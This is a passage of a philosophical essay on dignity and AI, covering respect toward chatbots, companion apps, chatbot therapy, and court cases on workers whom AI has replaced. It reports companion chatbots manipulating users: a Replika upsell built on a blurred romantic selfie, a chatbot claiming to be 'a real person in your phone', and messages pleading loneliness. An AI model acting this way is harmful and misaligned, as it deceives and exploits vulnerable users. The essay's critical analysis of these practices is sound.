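Van der Rijt and colleagues apply the idea of self-respect to chatbots. They rely on Darwall's later work, in which dignity includes the authority to make claims on other people and hold them to account. Someone who says "you're standing on my foot" expects the other person to move because she has a right to ask, and he can make the same demand of her. Darwall calls this relation second-personal, after the grammatical "you". The argument runs roughly like this:

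- Human dignity includes the authority to make claims on others, and respecting people means recognising that authority in them.
- This respect is mutual, so it makes sense only towards someone who could recognise the same authority in return.
- Current chatbots imitate the language of people who respect each other but lack the moral and rational capacities that such respect requires.
- People readily treat chatbots as if they had those capacities, and companies seem to design them to produce this response.
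- So a user who shows a chatbot this kind of respect gives it to something that cannot return it.
- Doing so is incompatible with her own dignity, which she has a duty to respect.

They discuss the use of chatbots for finding information, customer service, advice and companionship. They describe the violations as subtle but significant, and think growing social pressure to use chatbots makes them worse. Since the premises concern what current chatbots lack, the argument would not apply to any future system that could recognise a person's authority.

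The last two steps are the most doubtful. The deferential wife in Hill's example places herself below an equal. A user who apologises to a chatbot makes a different mistake, because she overrates the chatbot but need not think any less of herself. If equal rank consists of rights and powers that everyone can share, she keeps hers even if she wrongly believes the chatbot has them too.

The argument works better when the user defers to the chatbot. A man might cancel dinner with his sister because his chatbot sent a message saying it would be lonely. He sets aside real claims, his own and his sister's, for one that does not exist. Some Replika users who put the chatbot's needs first seem to have done something like this. The man may know that the chatbot cannot be lonely and still feel that he must ask its permission, so a factual mistake may not explain his deference.

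### Diaries, dogs and novels

Anne Frank addressed much of her diary to an imaginary friend called Kitty, who could never respect her in return, and nobody thinks this showed a lack of self-respect. A defender of the mimicry argument can reply that a diary does not answer back or ask for anything, so the writer never submits to it. But the same defence applies to people who use a chatbot as a diary with replies, to put their thoughts in order.

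Pets are a harder case for the argument. A woman who steps on her dog's paw says sorry and means it, although the dog cannot hold her to account or acknowledge her rights. People apologize to babies in the same way. If showing respect that cannot be returned offended self-respect, these apologies would too. The obvious difference is that dogs and babies can be hurt, so the apology expresses concern for something real. On that explanation, the chatbot user is mistaken about what deserves concern, and reciprocity matters less than van der Rijt and colleagues' argument requires.

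Politeness to a chatbot is a weak sign of misplaced respect, since a person may type "thank you" from habit or to avoid getting used to giving orders. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) mentions people who feel pressure to be polite to chatbots, but argues that nobody owes a chatbot respect in conversation, because it cannot feel belittled.

Fiction is the closest parallel to chatbot companionship. Readers have wept over Goethe's young Werther for 250 years without believing that he needed their help. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) treats chatbots as fictional worlds, and a user who plays at romance with one may be doing what readers and actors do. But a novel ends and does not adapt to its reader, while a companion app can respond to what keeps a particular user talking and may ask her for money.

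### Users who know it is a machine

New Polity's *In Defense of AI Chatbots* limits the objection to people who tend to treat chatbots as persons and allows others to use them. This seems right, but it is hard for people to tell which group they are in. Monti and colleagues each used Replika for about two weeks in 2023. They understood how the software worked and found the conversation unconvincing, yet one kept wanting to write "she" for the chatbot, and another briefly wondered whether it was being sarcastic.

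*Should Men Be Ashamed of Their AI Girlfriends?* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a mistake that users can make even when they know no human is typing. They may think that one lasting companion remembers last night's conversation, when thousands of different servers produce the text. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked*, Kaczmarek considers a man who knows that his AI girlfriend is a program but lets her declarations of love make him feel attractive. Kaczmarek thinks the man fails in a duty to try not to be wrong about himself and the world. Other values can outweigh this duty, and failing in it rarely justifies blame. The man may tell himself that he should not settle for a simulation, but other people may have no business telling him so.

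This explains the unease about the man more simply than the mimicry argument does. He would be making the same mistake if he paid a woman to flatter him and half believed her, though she could also despise him, as the mocking therapist despises his clients, and a program could not. If he has no illusions about the program, and talking to it does not keep him from other people, the objection seems to be little more than a preference for a different sort of life.

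### What the makers owe

A duty to oneself is a poor basis for a ban. In 1991 a French mayor banned a nightclub's dwarf-throwing contest, and in 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld the ban on grounds of dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, the performer, wore padding and had agreed to be thrown. He said it was the ban that offended his dignity, because it took away his job. The court could at least point to a public spectacle that might affect how people saw others of his size, whereas someone talking to a chatbot in her bedroom has no audience.

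The companies' conduct is easier to judge, because it affects other people. Van der Rijt and colleagues give the example of Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula is said to have planned to make consul. The insult to senators who had to defer to the horse would have come from Caligula. Similarly, when a customer with a serious complaint can reach only a program that apologises fluently, the fault lies with the company, which chose to give her nobody who could answer for its behaviour. She does not fail in self-respect by arguing with the program.

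Companion apps raise the related problem of manipulation, which the autonomy framing also condemns. When one of the three researchers chose a "regular" selfie from Replika, the app sent a blurred romantic one with an offer to upgrade. At another point a chatbot generated the sentence "We are a real person in your phone". This resembles the false promise of Kant's borrower, since users would have less reason to act on their feelings if they saw clearly what caused them.

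Aylsworth and Castro argue that students who have ChatGPT write their humanities essays violate a duty to cultivate their own humanity. *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* criticises that argument and finds more promise in Kant's ban on using other people merely as means. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* holds companies responsible for harm because they can monitor conversations and change a chatbot after its release, even if they cannot fully control its output.

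*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) asks designers not to push users into treating a chatbot as a moral partner, because it cannot return their respect. This advice keeps the most useful part of the mimicry argument without blaming a lonely fifteen-year-old for lacking self-respect. Designers can follow it by removing messages in which the chatbot claims to be lonely or begs the user to stay. But removing all warmth would be a mistake, because students in the Israeli trial who felt a stronger bond with Kai used it more, and those who used it more tended to improve more.

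### Therapists for those who can pay

A health service that assigns patients a chatbot needs a different justification from a person who chooses one. It might argue that it has no alternative. Dartmouth cites an average of 1,600 American patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week for 46 weeks a year can offer eight sessions each to about 144 people, or 9% of them. A rule that every patient must see a human would leave most of the others without treatment. Kuta and colleagues report that waiting times average more than three months, so even patients who choose a chatbot themselves may do so because the alternative is a long wait.

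The service must still choose who gets the 144 places. It might give them to the most seriously ill, or to whoever can pay £60 a session, and offer everyone else a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot works as well as a therapist for every patient, so that nobody's health suffers under either arrangement. If places go to the most seriously ill, the patients with chatbots have little to complain about, since the service considered everyone's needs by the same standard. If places go to those who can pay, the others can say that whether a person listened to their troubles depended on money.

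If chatbots became clearly better than therapists and expensive to run, rich patients would buy the chatbots and poor patients would have to make do with people. The poor would then have much the same complaint, even though their therapists were human. So the wrong lies mainly in ranking patients, which is wrong on the status account, as two-tier courts are. The ranking is also unfair, but the unfairness concerns people's standing, because by assumption nobody's health has suffered.

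Few people think that private hospital rooms for the rich insult everyone on the ward, but reserving human therapists for the rich may be different because of what human attention conveys. Institute for Ethics in AI's *What Should We Do About Chatbots?* discusses an idea from the philosopher Cora Diamond. A vegetarian who objects only to killing animals could eat a sheep that had died in an accident, but nobody thinks of a person who died in an accident as food. Diamond thinks that not seeing people as food is part of seeing them as fellow human beings, and does not follow from anyone's interests. Responding in person to someone in despair could also be part of seeing them as a fellow human being. If so, a service that leaves only its poorer patients without such a response fails to treat them fully as fellow human beings, which is worse than denying them a comfort. The argument does not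 apply to a patient who wants to be left alone with the machine.

Many poor patients had no therapy before chatbots existed, so chatbots did not create this inequality, and one that helps these patients improves their lives. It could also make the inequality easier to ignore. A list of 1,400 people waiting for a therapist embarrasses a government, but if those people have an app, they can appear to be receiving a service already. Dolan reports that students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy. Some may no longer have needed it, but others may have stopped expecting a person to be available.

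Much therefore depends on whether the service keeps a patient on the waiting list for a therapist after giving her the app. If it does, she has gained something without giving anything up. If it closes her case because she has the app, it has used the chatbot to end its obligation to her, and it should have to show that it would do the same to a patient who could pay.

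## Workers whose jobs AI takes over

When a health service replaces therapists with a chatbot, the therapists, like the patients, may have a complaint. Susienka worries that a judge who lets software decide loses some of her own dignity, but that judge keeps her job and salary, which a displaced worker may lose. Displaced workers also differ from the Uber drivers because a manager usually decides to dismiss them, and the software only takes over their work afterwards.

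### Three rulings in China and one in Rome

Liu had collected map data by hand for a Beijing technology company since 2009, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In early 2024 the company switched to automated collection with AI and closed Liu's department, and at the end of the year it dismissed Liu. It cited a clause of China's Labour Contract Law that lets employers end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform. According to Beijing Daily's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025), the arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because they thought the clause covered events that a company can neither foresee nor resist, such as a natural disaster or a move forced by a change in the law. They reasoned that the company had chosen AI to stay competitive, so by dismissing Liu it had passed an ordinary business risk on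 to a worker.

A court in Hangzhou published a similar case in April 2026. Zhou, a quality supervisor, checked the output of large language models until such models took over the checking. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), his company offered him a lower post that cut his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan, and dismissed him when he refused. It also offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation, enough to cover the pay cut for 31 months. Zhou asked for more, and the arbitrators and two courts agreed with him. The judges did not accept a post with a 40% pay cut as a reasonable alternative. Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, adds that the court ruled that companies cannot unilaterally cut pay because of technological progress.

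In June a court in Guangzhou published the case of Wei, a graphic designer. When AI took over his work, his employer paid him 41,000 yuan. The judges made his employer pay another 35,000. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) quotes the judge, Chen Shiyuan: "Employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees."

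Zhou and Wei both received money instead of getting their old jobs back. Chinese law sets compensation for unlawful dismissal at twice the ordinary severance pay, so the rulings make replacing a worker more expensive but do not forbid it. The rulings may have a limited effect in practice, since Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell University, doubts that the Chinese state enforces its labour laws rigorously.

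In Italy, the Tribunale di Roma (2025) ruled against another graphic designer, who had worked for a cybersecurity company for just over a year. The company was running out of money, its landlord was evicting it for unpaid rent, and it had already shed many staff. A manager told the court that he had started using AI tools because they were cheap, fast and good, and that he had gradually taken over the designer's tasks. The judge found that the company really needed to cut costs, that this had led to the dismissal, and that the designer could not fill any other post. Under Italian law, she wrote, the employer's interest in cutting a post it no longer needs then prevails over the worker's interest in keeping it. Bellini and Nigro (2026), in *Ammesso l'impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale*, note that AI had taken over only part of the designer's work.

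The two designers got different results mainly because the company in Rome was failing and national laws differ. AI made little difference. The Chinese arbitrators and judges could have reasoned the same way about ordinary software, or about a company that had moved the work to a cheaper city. In all four cases the reasons concerned risk, contracts and business need. The language about protecting workers' dignity came from a commentator on the Hangzhou case, Wang Tianyu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.

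### What work is supposed to give people

In the fourth chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV discusses the value of work, unemployment and an economy that respects dignity. A critic in Catholic Stand objects that these are "the categories of 1891 and 1981", the years of two earlier encyclicals on labour. In the later one, *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II argued that work has value primarily because a person does it, whatever it produces. A street sweeper's work therefore matters in the same way as a surgeon's. On this view, work gets its worth from the person, so a worker whose output no employer wants is worth as much as before. In Leo's terms, she keeps her ontological dignity, although unemployment may damage her social or existential dignity.

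The critic has a point about the dates, because the popes wrote in 1891 and 1981 for economies in which employers needed workers. They asked how employers should treat those workers, and a rule on fair wages for translators does little to help a translator whom no company needs.

A job can provide more than wages. Anca Gheaus, in Justice Everywhere's *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*, lists four goods that she and Lisa Herzog consider special: becoming excellent at something, contributing to other people's lives, working with others on a common project, and gaining respect. In an essay for IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher John Danaher quotes the labour lawyer Cynthia Estlund, who calls the workplace the most important place outside the family where adults cooperate and socialise.

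*Good Work: The Importance of Caring About Making a Social Contribution* treats social contribution as central to good work. The chance to do something for others may be enough to make a job good if it is not otherwise bad, but only for people who care about doing so. The political philosopher Michael Sandel applies a similar idea to whole societies. Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* quotes his view that much populist anger comes from working people who see prestige, as well as money, go to people who manage money instead of people who make useful things.

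On Nussbaum's account of dignity, a designer who now spends her day approving pictures that AI has drawn may keep her wage and still lose much of her chance to use practical reason at work. A Kantian might complain that a company that keeps her only while she is the cheapest source of drawings treats her merely as a tool. But Kant held that skill has a market price, so the complaint has to be about how the company treats her, not whether it keeps buying her drawings.

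### Dignity that nobody can lose

Almost nobody who defends human dignity thinks that babies, pensioners and people too ill to work have less of it, as they would if dignity came from work. But if dignity is inherent, losing a job cannot take it away. Pinker's puzzle about slavery then applies to unemployment too, because a loss of dignity cannot explain what is wrong with either.

The 1968 strike by refuse collectors in Memphis helps to separate two meanings of "the dignity of work": that work gives people their standing, and that workers have a standing others should respect. The men had dangerous, badly paid jobs and carried signs that read "I AM A MAN". They were claiming a standing that the city ignored every day, not one they had gained by collecting refuse. This fits the view of Rueda and colleagues that people violate dignity by treating someone as if she had none.

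According to this reply, replacing a worker with AI violates his dignity only if somebody treats him as someone without standing. Zhou's lawyer said that Zhou suffered "acute professional anxiety" after losing his job (The Star, *Fired over AI, vindicated by court*, 2026). His anxiety shows that he was harmed, and perhaps that he expected others to think less of him, but not that his employer treated him as someone without standing. To show that, he would have to point to something the company did, such as offering him a pay cut as if he had no choice but to take it.

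### Replaced on full pay

Most displaced workers lose money, which makes it hard to see what else they lose. Suppose an insurance company employs a 45-year-old translator. AI now translates as accurately as she does, so the company cuts her job but keeps paying her salary, with the usual rises, until she retires on a full pension. Financially, she is as well off as a colleague whose job the company kept.

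Research on unemployment suggests that workers who lose their jobs to AI may lose a good deal besides income. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had more free time but borrowed fewer library books. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, contacts outside the family, shared purposes, a status and regular activity. The villagers had also become very poor, which could explain much of what she saw. But in 1998 Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, using surveys that followed the same German men for several years, found that unemployment reduced the men's satisfaction with life by far more than the loss of income could explain.

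An experiment by the economist Reshmaan Hussam and her colleagues, published in 2022, comes closer to the translator's case. Among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, some received weekly cash, some received about the same amount for doing a simple job, and a control group received neither the weekly cash nor the job. The job improved psychological well-being, especially men's, but the cash alone did not. Two-thirds of those who had worked were willing to continue for a while without pay. The refugees were not legally allowed to work and had few other ways to fill a day, so the effect would probably be smaller for a translator with friends, savings and a garden.

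Part of the loss also seems to come from what others think of people without work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they retired, although their daily lives changed little. A pensioner has a respectable reason not to work. If the translator can tell her neighbours that she has retired early, she may escape much of the shame of unemployment.

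All of these losses count under the welfare framing if welfare includes more than money. The shame is also a loss of social dignity. To find out whether AI adds a separate wrong, we have to compare her case with one that differs only in who or what replaces her. If the company had given her work to an equally good translator in another city, on the same terms, she would have lost the same timetable, colleagues and sense of purpose.

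In 2019 Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but would rather lose their own jobs to robots. Losing to a robot threatened their self-worth less, because people compare themselves less with robots than with other people. This is a reason to doubt that replacement by AI is especially degrading. The result might not hold for translators, though, because software that writes fluent prose may feel more like a rival than a robot arm does.

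### What a company cannot give back

If the translator asks to keep working anyway, the company could give her documents to translate and then throw her translations away. In *Notes from the House of the Dead*, Dostoevsky, who had been a convict in Siberia, wrote that the way to crush a man completely would be to give him utterly useless work, such as pouring water from one tub into another and back again. The translator would probably find a pretend job more humiliating than early retirement, especially if she discovered the pretence herself.

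Part of the translator's loss, then, is that other people no longer need her to translate. That need disappeared when AI became able to translate as well as she does for very little money, much as the need for a well-digger disappears when a town lays water pipes. Her employer did not take it from her, and she can grieve over the loss without anyone having wronged her. This is awkward for the contribution argument, because no employer can promise to preserve the good that seems most important to many workers.

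Consent changes the case less than one might expect. If the company lets the translator choose between full pay at home and staying to check difficult texts, and she goes home, it is hard to see what she could complain about. If it sends her home against her will, she loses some control over her life. But so does a freelance translator whose clients go elsewhere, and few people think clients must keep buying. The law gives employees more protection because they depend on one employer, which is also a reason to protect them when something other than AI displaces them.

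A worker's choice can also mean very little. If a translator must choose between early retirement on 60% of her pay and dismissal with three months' wages, her agreement to retire shows only that she prefers the smaller loss. Workers' choices also affect their colleagues. If 60 of her company's 80 translators take full pay and leave, the remaining 20 keep their jobs but lose most of the community that made the jobs worth keeping, even though each of the 60 chose reasonably and no one disrespected the other 20.

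### The case for ending paid work

Danaher thinks people should welcome the end of most paid work if they can arrange it well. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time. Employers have a great deal of power over their staff, many jobs are insecure, and work fills people's thoughts even at home. He thinks competition keeps these problems in place, so a decent employer can do little about them. People could find excellence, company and respect elsewhere, for example in games, hobbies and local groups.

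Many jobs do badly on every account of dignity, which is a serious problem for anyone who defends jobs in its name. A warehouse worker whose scanner times her trips to the toilet has little chance to use practical reason, and her employer does not treat her as an equal. If a machine took over her job and she kept her pay, dignity would be a reason to welcome the change. The Chinese government accepts part of this argument. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that guidelines issued in October give priority to using AI where the work is dangerous or workers are scarce.

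The argument that AI frees people from degrading jobs depends heavily on pay. Displaced workers rarely keep their salaries, and in China they enter a labour market where about 17% of young people are unemployed and more than 200 million people do gig work. The Star reports that Japanese, British and South Korean officials have suggested paying a basic income to workers displaced by technology, and that a Chinese technology founder has called for an insurance scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI. Until such a scheme exists, a person AI has freed from a degrading job may have to take a worse one.

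Danaher's argument also depends on people finding substitutes for the goods of work. Contribution is the hardest to replace, because AI can make unpaid help unnecessary too. A retired accountant who does her neighbours' tax returns may find that they now ask a chatbot. Help that depends on who gives it, such as coaching a children's football team or sitting with a friend in hospital, seems likely to last longer. Danaher worries that automation outside work will leave people with less to achieve. But a society could esteem coaching and caring more than it does now, and Sandel's complaint about where prestige goes is a reason to do so, whether or not the jobs disappear.

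### How a company replaces its workers

A company that is entitled to replace its workers can still wrong them by the way it does so. For example, the Hangzhou court in Zhou's case stressed that a change of post must come from fair negotiation, China Daily reports. Workers who hear about the change on their last day cannot retrain, look for other jobs or suggest another plan beforehand. Since 1975, EU law has required companies to consult workers' representatives before mass dismissals.

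China's October guidelines deal mostly with this side of the problem. EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) reports that the guidelines ask employers to give advance notice and help people change jobs before using AI on a large scale. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) lists training, stronger social security and a way to assess the risk to employment before companies adopt AI. These measures would help workers, but they are mostly things that officials and employers do for them. On the status account, workers should also have a say, which a notice period does not give them.

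The clearest wrong involves deception. Suppose the insurance company asks its translators to correct AI drafts for six months and tells them that the tool will make their work easier. In fact, their corrections train the system that will replace all 80 of them, saving the company just over £3 million a year in salaries. The company has treated them much as Kant's borrower treated the lender. If it had told them the truth, they could have refused or asked for a share of the savings, and some might have agreed to train the system for a good price.

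Before AI, companies were already making workers train their replacements. In 2015 The New York Times reported that Disney had laid off about 250 technology workers in Florida, some of whom had to train the outsourced staff who took over their jobs. The workers knew what was happening, so Disney did not deceive them about that, but many found it humiliating to teach their replacements in order to receive severance pay. A welfare standard already counts that humiliation as a harm, and the workers' weak bargaining position explains why they put up with it. Someone who defends dignity as a standard could add that Disney made them take part in their own dismissal, an objection that applies equally to a translator who trains a program to do their job.

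AI makes it easier to impersonate workers who have left. The Hangzhou government's article mentions a company in Shandong that used a digital replica of a former employee to continue his tasks, and a trend among software developers of turning people's abilities into reusable AI "skills". Departing workers have always left manuals and files behind, and a successor who follows them does no wrong. But a replica that answers clients in a former employee's name and manner makes him appear to say things he never said. He could object to that even if the company had paid him well and found him a better job. He could also object if a human colleague signed letters with his name, so his complaint is about impersonation, and it would end if the company gave the program its own name.
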